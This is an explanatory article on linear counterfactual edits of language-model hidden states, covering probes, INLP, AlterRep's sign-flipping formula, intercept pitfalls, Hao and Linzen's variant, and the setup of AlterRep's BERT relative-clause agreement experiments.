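# Linear Counterfactual Edits of Hidden States: AlterRep and Related Methods

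## What are hidden states, linear probes and counterfactual edits?

A linear counterfactual edit changes the numbers inside a language model while it processes a sentence, to make them encode a different value of some property, such as a plural subject where the sentence has a singular one. Linear classifiers supply the direction of the change, and the model finishes its computation from the altered numbers. If its predictions shift to match the new value, the researcher has evidence that the model uses the property. Merely finding the property encoded in the model doesn't provide that evidence. The best-known method of this kind is AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) to study how BERT, a language model from Google, handles relative clauses.

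### Hidden states and the forward pass

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of numbers for each token position. It revises these lists in a fixed series of steps called layers. The list at one position after one layer is a hidden state, usually written h. It is a vector, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. BERT-base, the smaller of the two models in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

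Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. Self-attention contributes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, so that the position of a verb can take up information from a subject several words away. A feed-forward network then contributes a further update, which it computes from that position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step for layer ℓ as

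h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. One complete run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. Layer 7, for example, takes only the hidden states from layer 6 as input, so overwriting one of those states changes the rest of the forward pass without changing the text or the model's weights.

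Most current models learn to predict the next word from the words to its left. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Edits usually target the position whose hidden state produces the prediction, which is the masked position in BERT and the latest token in a next-word model.

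### Agreement and attractors

Most experiments with linear edits use subject-verb agreement. A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "cabinet" is next to the verb but has the wrong number. Such a noun is called an attractor, and it can mislead a system that relies on word order instead of sentence structure. Linzen and colleagues found in 2016 that an older, recurrent language model did much worse than chance when four attractors came between the subject and the verb. Goldberg found in 2019 that BERT was close to perfect on the same task, and that extra attractors made no noticeable difference.

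It is fairly clear that BERT gets agreement right, but much less clear how. The AlterRep study uses sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where the blank is the masked token and the right verb is "is". The attractor "officers" belongs to a relative clause, "the officers love", which modifies "skater". Under English grammar, a system has to treat the blank as outside that clause to pick the right subject. Ravfogel, Prasad and their co-authors edit this property. If the hidden state at the blank comes to encode "inside the relative clause", the verb should agree with "officers", and probability should move from "is" to "are".

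Other experiments edit grammatical number itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where changing the number from singular to plural should change the model's prediction from "opens" to "open". Agreement suits this kind of test because grammar determines in advance which of the two words should become more likely.

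### Linear probes

Before researchers can change how a hidden state encodes grammatical number, they have to find where it is encoded. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a hidden state. Researchers run sentences with known labels (singular or plural subject, for example) through the model and record the hidden states at a chosen layer. They train the probe on these hidden states, then test it on hidden states from new sentences.

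A linear probe consists of a weight vector w. It multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the products, which gives the score w·h. For example, a positive score might mean plural and a negative score singular. Many probes also add a constant to the score, but the geometry is easier to follow without it. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary, called the separating hyperplane, where the probe predicts neither class. In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a line perpendicular to w.

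Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, that w = (0.6, 0.8), and that h = (7, 1). The score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, so the probe reads plural. Orthogonal projection splits h into a piece along w and a piece at right angles to it. Since w has length 1, the piece along w is the score times w:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

Subtracting (3, 4) from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3), which has a score of 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The probe's score for h therefore depends only on the (3, 4) piece, and adding (4, −3) to h ten times would leave the score at 5.

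The line along w is the probe's rowspace, and the boundary line is its nullspace. With several probes, the rowspace is the subspace spanned by their weight vectors, and the nullspace is everything at right angles to it. The point (4, −3) is also the closest point to h on the boundary, 5 units away. For this reason, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes orthogonal projection as the least harmful linear way to remove the information a probe uses. Among projections onto the full nullspace, it disturbs distances least. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the weight vector generally does not point from the average singular state to the average plural one.

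### What a successful probe leaves open

Researchers used probes widely between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in models' hidden states, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026). But a powerful probe can memorise its training labels, or piece the property together from irrelevant cues, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. This is one argument for keeping probes linear. Even a linear probe, however, does not show whether any later layer uses the information it finds.

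Models encode some information that is useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built synthetic datasets in which a linguistic property varied at random, independently of the network's task. A probe still recovered the property from the network's hidden states well above chance.

Causal probing tries to close this gap by intervening. The researcher runs the model up to some layer, uses a probe to alter a hidden state, and passes the altered state to the next layer. The forward pass then continues as usual, and comparing its predictions with those of the unaltered run shows the effect of the change. According to Millière, Giulianelli and colleagues tried an early version in 2018. When a recurrent model got agreement wrong, they used a probe to shift its hidden states toward the correct grammatical number, and its accuracy rose.

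In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a probe's accuracy at predicting a property can be a poor guide to how much the model uses that property. They removed properties from BERT's last layer with INLP, a procedure that trains a probe, removes its direction from the data and repeats until no new probe does better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures below are percentages.

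| Property removed | Input word | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | visible | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Start of a phrase | visible | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Coarse part of speech | masked | 84.40 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 |
| Start of a phrase | masked | 85.53 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 |

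A probe identifies the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59.25% expected from guessing. Yet removing this information did not lower the model's accuracy when the word was visible, and lowered it by less than one percentage point when the word was masked. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in both settings, and removing the same number of random directions accounts for only a small share of that loss. This control matters because part of speech took up many more directions than phrase starts did (264 against 36 with the word visible), and removing more directions tends to do more damage.

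The phrase-start result applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they repeated the removal at each layer with masked input, the loss for phrase starts was greatest in the middle layers, though still not large.

The same gap appears in newer models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's hidden states into thousands of finer features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained for this purpose. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe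 flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Over five runs on resampled data, the difference between features that ranked high on both counts and those that ranked high only for the probe was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%, so the probe-only features also had some effect on the model's answers.

### Erasure and counterfactual edits

Amnesic probing is a form of erasure: it takes a property out of the hidden state and puts no other value in its place. In the two-dimensional example, erasure drops the (3, 4) piece and keeps (4, −3), which lies on the boundary. A counterfactual edit goes on to the other side. The simplest version reverses the (3, 4) piece and keeps the rest:

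(4, −3) − (3, 4) = (1, −7).

The score is now −5, so the probe predicts singular as strongly as it predicted plural before. The new point is the mirror image of the old one across the boundary. AlterRep generalises this step to several probes and an adjustable distance.

Canby and colleagues write erasure as do(Z = 0) and a counterfactual edit as do(Z = z′), where Z is the property and z′ its new value. If the property is number, an independent probe would assign equal probability to singular and plural after an ideal erasure, and probability 1 to the new value after an ideal counterfactual edit. Real edits fall short of both ideals and can also change other properties unintentionally.

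Erasure and counterfactual edits also test different things. Erasure tests whether a model gets worse without a property, but how it gets worse can be hard to interpret. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a". This is good evidence that part of speech mattered, but it does not show that BERT used it as grammar prescribes. A counterfactual edit allows a more specific prediction. If the edit merely removed the subject's number, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely, whereas if it really replaced singular with plural, "are" should become more likely than "is".

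### Two senses of "counterfactual"

In the AlterRep paper, Ravfogel and colleagues take the word "counterfactual" from research on counterfactual examples, where it means a version of something that differs from the original in only one respect. The altered hidden state is, at least approximately, a counterfactual in this sense.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation much of this research draws on, uses the word "counterfactual" more strictly. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe his three levels of causal reasoning in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Association concerns which things occur together. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes part of the system. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular past case if that part had been different but all the chance events had stayed the same.

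A language model's output involves chance because the model draws each word from its probabilities. One way to make the draw is to add a random number to each word's logit and pick the word with the highest total. Suppose "is" has a logit of 2.0 and "are" 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.4. The totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the model writes "is". If an edit swaps the two logits and the random numbers stay the same, the totals become 1.7 and 2.4, so the counterfactual word is "are". With new random numbers, say 1.1 and 0.1, the edited model would write "is" again, but this would not show what the edit would have changed in the original case. Usually only the finished text is available, so Ravfogel, Svete and their co-authors first infer which random numbers could have produced it and then reuse them after the edit. The counterfactual depends on how the draw works, since two sampling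 mechanisms can give the same probabilities under every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues note in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) that the edits in AlterRep and similar methods are interventions by Pearl's standard rather than counterfactuals, because they replace one hidden state with another and do not replay any randomness. The edits are still commonly called counterfactual. The distinction matters little for agreement experiments, because they compare the probabilities of two verb forms and never sample a word. It matters more when someone asks how a particular generated text would have read with the edit.

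## How does AlterRep move a hidden state across the boundary?

AlterRep extends the mirror image from the two-dimensional example, which took (7, 1) to (1, −7), by using several probes instead of one and letting the researcher choose how far the state moves past the probes' boundaries. The probes come from INLP, the erasure procedure behind amnesic probing. AlterRep keeps the part of the hidden state that erasure would remove, and sets the signs of its components along the probe directions so that all the probes predict the value the researcher wants.

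### Collecting directions with INLP

INLP needs a set of hidden states with labels, such as singular and plural. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Scale its weight vector w to length 1.
3. Replace every hidden state h in the training set with h − (w·h)w, which removes its component along w.

The next round starts from the altered states. The old weight vector gives all of them a score of zero, so the new probe has to separate the labels in some other way. After m rounds, the researcher has m weight vectors, w₁ to w_m. A property with more than two values needs a probe with one weight vector for each value, so one round can remove several directions, but AlterRep's formula handles only two values.

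One round is usually not enough, because a probe's weight vector may not point from one class average to the other. Suppose the average plural state is (2, 1), the average singular state is (−2, −1), and training produces w₁ = (1, 0). Removing the component along w₁ leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1). A new probe with w₂ = (0, 1) can still separate many of the plural states from the singular ones.

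Removing gender information from word vectors takes many rounds. In *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar tested this on GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. After they removed three hand-picked directions (the differences between "he" and "she", "John" and "Mary", and "father" and "mother"), a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender association with 98.7% accuracy. Removing only the first direction that INLP learned reduced accuracy to 86%, but reaching chance required removing 35 learned directions.

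Ravfogel and colleagues report the full results in *Null It Out*. They used 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words, and their probes were support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes. SVM accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, as expected, because INLP removes only what linear probes can detect.

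AlterRep does not need the rounds to continue until new probes fail. The researcher can simply fix m in advance.

### Why the directions are orthogonal

AlterRep's guarantee depends on every pair of weight vectors being at right angles. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that they are when the probes are trained with a convex loss by stochastic gradient descent, starting from a zero weight vector. The loss measures the probe's errors, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. For a linear probe, each step adds a multiple of a training example to the weight vector.

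Round 1 removes each training example's component along w₁, so every example x in round 2 satisfies w₁·x = 0. The new weight vector, w₂, starts at zero, and training only adds multiples of these examples to it, so w₂ is also orthogonal to w₁. By the same reasoning, w₃ is orthogonal to both w₁ and w₂, and so on for later rounds.

An SVM with the usual penalty on large weights gives the same result wherever training starts. A component of w₂ along w₁ would increase the penalty without changing any score on the round-2 data, so the best w₂ has no such component.

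Orthogonality means that all the probes can be applied to the original hidden state, even though all but one of them learned from altered states. For w₂, the score on an altered state is

w₂·(h − (w₁·h)w₁) = w₂·h − (w₁·h)(w₂·w₁) = w₂·h.

It also means that each probe adds one new dimension to the rowspace. If m = 8 in BERT-base, the rowspace has 8 dimensions and the nullspace, where every probe's score is zero, has the other 760. Every hidden state is the sum of its nullspace part, written h_N, and its components along the weight vectors:

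h = h_N + Σ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ.

The sum runs over the m directions. Erasure keeps only h_N. Because the directions are orthogonal, the order of removal doesn't matter, and removing them twice has no further effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that removing the probe's direction w changes the distance between two states x and x′ by at most |w·x − w·x′|, the difference between their scores on the probe. Two states with equal scores therefore stay the same distance apart.

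### Setting the signs

Each probe's prediction depends only on the sign of its score wᵢ·h. To make every probe predict the negative value, we can make each score negative without changing its size, and leave the nullspace part as it is.

In the AlterRep paper, Ravfogel and colleagues write this with a function SIGN(x), which equals 1 if x is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The edited states are

h⁻ = h_N + α Σ (−1)^SIGN(wᵢ·h) (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

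h⁺ = h_N + α Σ (−1)^(1 − SIGN(wᵢ·h)) (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

where α is a positive number, the edit strength. In their study of relative clauses, h⁺ is meant to encode that the word is inside the clause and h⁻ that it is outside.

The powers of −1 look more complicated than they are. Take h⁻ and a component wᵢ·h = 5. SIGN gives 1, so the formula multiplies 5 by −1 and gets −5. If the component is −5 instead, SIGN gives 0, the formula multiplies by 1, and the result is again −5. In h⁻ every component becomes −|wᵢ·h|, and in h⁺ every component becomes |wᵢ·h|, before α scales it. Both formulas therefore reduce to one line:

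h± = h_N ± α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ.

The proof that this works is short. Take any one of the original probes, with weight vector wⱼ, and compute its score on h⁻:

wⱼ·h⁻ = wⱼ·h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| (wⱼ·wᵢ).

The term wⱼ·h_N is zero, because h_N lies in the nullspace. In the sum, wⱼ·wᵢ is zero for every i other than j, and wⱼ·wⱼ = 1 because the vector has length 1. Only one term remains:

wⱼ·h⁻ = −α |wⱼ·h|.

This is negative whenever wⱼ·h is nonzero. The same steps give wⱼ·h⁺ = α |wⱼ·h|, which is positive under the same condition. So all m probes predict the negative value for h⁻ and the positive value for h⁺, whatever they predicted for h.

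The exception for zero hardly matters for ordinary hidden states, which almost never fall exactly on a boundary. But AlterRep cannot put a value into a state after erasure, because erasure sets all the components to zero and changing their sign leaves them at zero.

AlterRep preserves a hidden state's distance from each boundary but discards which side it was on. Two hidden states that score 2 and −2 on some probe, and are otherwise identical, therefore end up as the same edited state.

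### A worked example, and the role of α

Let w₁ and w₂ be the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and let h = (2, −0.5, 3). The scores are 2 and −0.5, so the two probes disagree about the property. The nullspace part is (0, 0, 3). With α = 1, the negative edit makes both scores negative and the positive edit makes both positive:

h⁻ = (−2, −0.5, 3)

h⁺ = (2, 0.5, 3)

Each edit changes only the component that had the wrong sign, reflecting it exactly across the probe's boundary. The table gives the results for three edit strengths and the distance between h and each edited state.

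| α | h⁻ | Distance from h | h⁺ | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.2, −0.05, 3) | 2.2 | (0.2, 0.05, 3) | 1.9 |
| 1 | (−2, −0.5, 3) | 4.0 | (2, 0.5, 3) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−8, −2, 3) | 10.1 | (8, 2, 3) | 6.5 |

In the negative edit, any positive α, even 0.1, moves the state across the w₁ boundary, because α only affects how far beyond the boundary the state lands. At α = 0.1, the probes classify the state as intended, but by a small margin, and a component that was already on the intended side shrinks to a tenth of its size.

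When α is above 1, the edit also enlarges components that already have the desired sign. The second component of h was already negative, but the negative edit at α = 4 moves it from −0.5 to −2. If all the probes already classify a state as negative, the negative edit leaves it unchanged at α = 1 but multiplies all its rowspace components by four at α = 4.

The distance moved depends on the original scores as well as on α. A component with the wrong sign moves by (1 + α)|wᵢ·h|. At α = 4, a component with a score of 2 moves by 10, while one with a score of 0.01 moves by only 0.05 and ends at −0.04. A state that starts very close to a probe's boundary therefore stays close to it after the edit, unless α is very large. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted every probe to classify the edited state "with high confidence", but their proof guarantees only the sign of each score. Adding the same vector to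 every state avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that each state will cross the boundary.

A large α has its own cost. At α = 1 the edited state has the same length as the original, since only signs have changed. In general the squared length is

|h±|² = |h_N|² + α² |h_R|²,

where h_R is the rowspace part. In the example, the length goes from 3.6 to 8.8 at α = 4. The layers that receive the edited state may never have met anything like it.

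In the relative clause experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 and found similar trends at other strengths. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, BERT also made somewhat more agreement errors in control sentences without a relative clause. The researchers suggest that edits this strong may move the hidden state too far from the states BERT normally produces. The increase in errors was much smaller than in the sentences where they expected an effect, so it does not account for the main result. But an edit that affects sentences where the property has no role is no longer specific to that property, so a strength of 8 or more would be hard to justify.

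### How many directions?

Choosing the number of directions, m, also involves a compromise. If m is too small, the edit may leave part of the property's encoding unchanged. Increasing m adds directions that are more likely to reflect accidents of the training data, because INLP finds the most predictive directions early and each later probe has weaker evidence to work with.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues looked at what individual gender directions capture in a set of short biographies. The words closest to the first direction were "his" and "he" on one side and "herself" and "she" on the other. By the fifth direction, the male side consisted of "1935", "1955", "namely" and "1958", and the female side included "Roots" and "yoga". These words may reflect real differences in how people write about men and women, or they may be noise. AlterRep would flip the fifth direction just as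 it flips the first.

If m were 768 in BERT-base, INLP would return the entire space, leaving nothing in h_N, and the edit would fix the sign of every component of the hidden state. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this subspace would be exhaustive but useless for isolating relative clauses. They chose m = 8, and other values gave broadly the same pattern. But with m = 32 and m = 64, applying the edit to the embedding layer, before any self-attention, changed BERT's agreement predictions in control sentences. They suspect a spurious cue in that layer but did not investigate it.

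Far fewer directions may also be enough. *Null It Out* needed 35 rounds for gender in GloVe, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection based on the class averages. That projection also changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. The example with averages of (2, 1) and (−2, −1) suggests why. Removing the direction that joins the two averages brings them to the same point at once, whereas removing a probe's weight vector may leave part of the gap. The number of rounds INLP needs therefore depends partly on how the probes' directions are chosen, and a property that takes 35 rounds to remove may not occupy 35 dimensions.

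### Probes outside the guarantee

The proof covers only the m probes from INLP. Suppose a researcher trains another probe on new data and gets v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). In the worked example, this probe's first component lies in the rowspace and its third lies in the nullspace. Its score on the original state (2, −0.5, 3) is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. The negative edit with α = 1 reverses only the first term, so the score becomes −1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2, and the new probe still predicts the positive value. With α = 4, the score is −4.8 + 2.4 = −2.4, and the prediction changes.

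An α above 1 is useful in practice because a larger edit can change the prediction of a probe that only partly overlaps with the INLP directions. It cannot affect a probe such as (0, 0, 1), which uses only the nullspace part and gives a score of 3 at every edit strength. The later layers of the model may also use directions that INLP missed to detect the property, and the proof does not apply to them.

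The proof also fails if the weight vectors are not orthogonal, which can happen if the loss is not convex or training starts somewhere other than zero. For erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues solve this by adding up the matrices that project onto each weight vector and projecting the data onto the nullspace of the sum. A vector lies in that nullspace only if it is orthogonal to every weight vector, so the projection removes every probe's direction from the data even when those directions are not orthogonal to each other. This method also avoids the rounding errors that would build up from multiplying the projections together round by round.

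AlterRep needs more than this, because it treats the components along the weight vectors separately. Take w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 1). Both vectors have length 1, but the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The scores are 1 and 0.2. With α = 1 the formula gives

h⁻ = −1 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.88, −0.16).

The w₁ score is now −0.88, as intended. The w₂ score has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, because moving the hidden state against w₁ also moved it towards w₂. AlterRep users can rule this out by checking that the products wᵢ·wⱼ are close to zero.

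### Boundaries that miss the origin

The probes so far add no constant to their scores, so their boundaries all pass through the origin, where every number in h is zero. If a probe adds a constant b, called the intercept, its score is w·h + b and its boundary lies where w·h = −b. The proof in the AlterRep paper doesn't cover this case, because Ravfogel and colleagues define each probe's prediction as the sign of w·h alone.

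If a probe has an intercept, flipping the sign of w·h may not move the state across the boundary. If the w₁ probe in the worked example has an intercept of 4, its score on h = (2, −0.5, 3) is 2 + 4 = 6. The negative edit at α = 1 changes the first component to −2, and the new score is −2 + 4 = 2, which is still positive. At α = 4 the score is −8 + 4 = −4, and the edit succeeds. For a positive intercept b, the negative edit works only if α|w·h| is greater than b. With b = 4 and α = 4, it fails for every state with w·h between −1 and 1.

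A weak edit can move a state across the boundary in the wrong direction. If w·h = −6 and b = 4, the score is −2, so the probe already predicts the negative value. The negative edit with α = 0.5 changes w·h to −3, which raises the score to 1, and the probe now predicts the positive value.

The problem is worse if both classes lie on the same side of the origin. Suppose that w·h is about 10 for plural states and about 6 for singular ones, with a boundary at 8, so b = −8. A researcher would use h⁺ to turn a singular state into a plural one, but 6 is already positive, so the edit does nothing at α = 1. At α = 4 it raises w·h to 24, which the probe classifies as plural. A large α can therefore hide a missing intercept, but it overshoots the typical plural value of 10.

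The correct reflection uses the full score, intercept included. For a weight vector of length 1 it is

h′ = h − 2(w·h + b)w.

The edited state's score is −(w·h + b), the negative of the original score. In the last example, a plural state at 10 has a score of 2 and moves to 6, where the singular states are. In the example with b = 4, the state (2, −0.5, 3) moves to (−10, −0.5, 3), and its score goes from 6 to −6. If w is not a unit vector, the second term must be divided by the squared length of w.

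The same correction works for several orthogonal probes. Write sᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ for the full score of each one. The edit becomes

h± = h_N + Σ (−bᵢ ± α|sᵢ|) wᵢ.

On this state, each probe's full score is α|sᵢ| for the positive edit and −α|sᵢ| for the negative one, so the original guarantee holds again. Scaling a weight vector to length 1 requires dividing its intercept by the vector's original length.

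Ignoring the intercept does not cause this problem in INLP itself. After erasure, w·h is zero for every state, so a probe with intercept b gives every state the score b and makes the same prediction for all of them, which is all that erasure requires. This may explain why AlterRep, which uses INLP's directions, leaves the intercept out of its mathematics.

It is uncertain whether the intercept affected the published experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their SVMs with scikit-learn, whose linear SVMs fit an intercept by default. Their paper does not report this setting or link to code. The README for the INLP code released with *nullspace projection* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does not specify it either. It points to an implementation in src/debias.py and offers finished projection matrices for GloVe and BERT, but these matrices contain no intercept and do not preserve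 the separate weight vectors that AlterRep needs.

An intercept would weaken the mathematical guarantee that the edit moves a hidden state across each boundary, but it would not invalidate the behavioural results, which come from BERT's predictions after the edit. With α = 4, the edit may have moved states across most boundaries anyway. But a null result would be harder to interpret, since some of the edited states might never have crossed.

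According to skglm's *Computation of the intercept*, packages such as liblinear fit the intercept by adding an extra number, always equal to 1, to every data point and learning a weight for it like any other. In this larger space the boundary does pass through the origin, and AlterRep's proof would apply. But a true reflection there would usually have to change the extra 1, which the language model's hidden state doesn't contain. According to the same note, penalising this weight along with the others can change the solution, so the learned boundary may not be where an unpenalised intercept would put it.

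The simplest precaution is to subtract the average training state from every hidden state and train the probes without an intercept. The researcher then edits the centred state and adds the average back before the forward pass continues. The boundary now passes through the average state instead of the origin, and the proof applies exactly to the centred states. If the classes differ greatly in size or spread, a boundary through the average may separate them poorly, in which case the formula with intercepts works better.

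### Flipping every coordinate instead

A closely related edit comes from Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They also find orthogonal directions with INLP, scale them to length 1 and call them b₁ to b_k (these are vectors, not intercepts). The coordinate of h along bⱼ is λⱼ = bⱼ·h, and the edited state is

h̃ = h − α Σ λⱼbⱼ.

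Since the sum is simply the rowspace part of h, this is the same as

h̃ = h_N + (1 − α)h_R.

Hao and Linzen use α differently from AlterRep. At α = 1, their edit erases the rowspace part. At α = 2, it flips the sign of the rowspace part and keeps its size, as AlterRep does at α = 1. To find each new direction, Hao and Linzen apply the α = 1 edit to the training data, using the directions they already have, and then train another probe.

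In the worked example, Hao and Linzen's edit with α = 2 turns (2, −0.5, 3) into (−2, 0.5, 3). The first two coordinates change sign, so both probes switch answers and still differ from each other. AlterRep's negative edit gives (−2, −0.5, 3), which both probes classify as negative. Hao and Linzen's edit reverses each probe's classification, whereas AlterRep sets them all to a chosen value. If a probe misclassifies the original state, it will therefore also be wrong after Hao and Linzen's edit, but right after AlterRep's.

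When every coordinate starts with the wrong sign, the two methods give the same result if AlterRep's α is one less than Hao and Linzen's. The papers' main settings match in that case, since Ravfogel and colleagues use eight directions and α = 4, and Hao and Linzen concentrate on eight directions and α = 5. Any difference between their findings, such as Hao and Linzen's much larger effects on verb agreement, is therefore unlikely to come from the strength of the edit alone.

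One mathematical advantage of Hao and Linzen's edit is that it depends only on the rowspace as a whole. Any set of orthogonal, unit-length directions for that subspace would give the same edited state. AlterRep takes the absolute value along each direction separately, so rotating the directions within the rowspace changes its result, and the edit depends on the particular probes that INLP happened to find. In the worked example, rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees gives directions of about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), on which h scores about 1.06 and −1.77. The negative edit at α = 1 would then produce (0.5, −2, 3) instead of (−2, −0.5, 3). The original w₁ probe would classify (0.5, −2, 3) as positive, even though the rowspace and nullspace have not changed.

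Both edits assume that the origin lies between the singular and plural states. Hao and Linzen assume that if certain coordinates encode one grammatical number, their negatives encode the other. If singular states were at 6 and plural states at 10, their edit with α = 2 would move a singular state to −6, away from the plural states. A larger α would only move it further away.

Work on image models uses the same reflection. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, split the vector z that a vision model computes for an image into components and flip the sign of one component at a time, so that a decoder can turn each edited vector back into a picture. They also reverse a linear probe's score by moving along a chosen direction v, which need not be the probe's own weight vector. The change they add is

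−2 (w·z) / (w·v) × v,

after which the probe's score is exactly −w·z. If v is the unit vector w, this is the ordinary mirror image. The less v overlaps with w, the further the state has to travel. With a score of 5 and both vectors of length 1, a move along w covers a distance of 10, and a move along a direction with w·v = 0.5 covers 20. Their probe has no intercept, but replacing w·z with w·z + b in the formula would allow for one.

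## What did the edit change in BERT's handling of relative clauses?

When Ravfogel and colleagues edited the hidden state of a masked verb so that their probes classified it as inside a relative clause, BERT-base became more likely to choose the wrong verb. The average probability of an error rose from 8% to at most about 22%. In sentences where the clause boundary should make no difference, they found no significant change.

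### Why the effect should depend on an attractor

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", marking the blank as inside the clause should move probability from "is" to "are", because "officers" is an attractor. In "The skater that the officer loves ___ happy", the same edit should change nothing, because both nouns are singular and take "is".

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore made three predictions:

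1. In sentences with an attractor, the "inside" edit (h⁺) will raise the probability of an error and the "outside" edit (h⁻) will lower it.
2. Neither edit will have an effect when the two nouns match in number or when the sentence has no relative clause.
3. If BERT represents the boundaries of all relative clauses in a shared way, directions learned from one type of clause will also work on the others.

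The first prediction has a weakness, because only two of the study's five types of relative clause have a subject of their own. The examples below are slightly shortened.

| Type of clause | Example | Subject of the clause's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. | employee |
| Object, reduced | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. | employee |
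| Passive | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. | conspiracy |
| Passive, reduced | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country. | conspiracy |
| Subject | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings. | employee |

In the last three types, the clause's verb and the main verb share a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate their first prediction with a sentence of this kind, "The officers that love the skater ___ nice". A verb inside that clause would agree with "officers", as "love" does, so even a model that treated the blank as part of the clause should predict "are", unless it used a cruder rule, such as agreeing with the noun inside the clause. The object relatives are therefore the cleaner test. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), the source of most of the test sentences,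 also identifies them as the type that most clearly requires a hierarchical analysis.

### Training and test sentences

To train the probes, Ravfogel and colleagues generated 4,800 sentences for each clause type from templates with matched vocabulary. They added two control sets of the same size, in which "and" joins two verb phrases without a relative clause. In "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", the words of "that liked the book" are positive examples, and negative examples come from the rest of the sentence or from a control such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Because "book" is inside a relative clause in the first sentence but not in the second, a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the word.

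All the training verbs are in the past tense, because a form like "liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects. If the probes had been trained on verbs that show number, the edit might have switched "is" to "are" directly, without involving clause boundaries. The precaution is incomplete, since nouns still show number, and so does "was" in the full passives.

The researchers then used INLP to find eight directions for each clause type (m = 8). They edited one layer at a time with α = 4, changing only the hidden state at the masked verb, and let the forward pass continue.

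The test sentences came from Marvin and Linzen's subject and object relatives, and Ravfogel and colleagues added matching passives. They kept only sentences whose main verb was "is" or "are", because both words are very common, and used 1,750 sentences per construction. BERT receives the whole sentence, including the words after the verb, with only the verb masked. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) had used a similar procedure to adapt such tests to BERT.

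The main measure is the error probability:

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb)).

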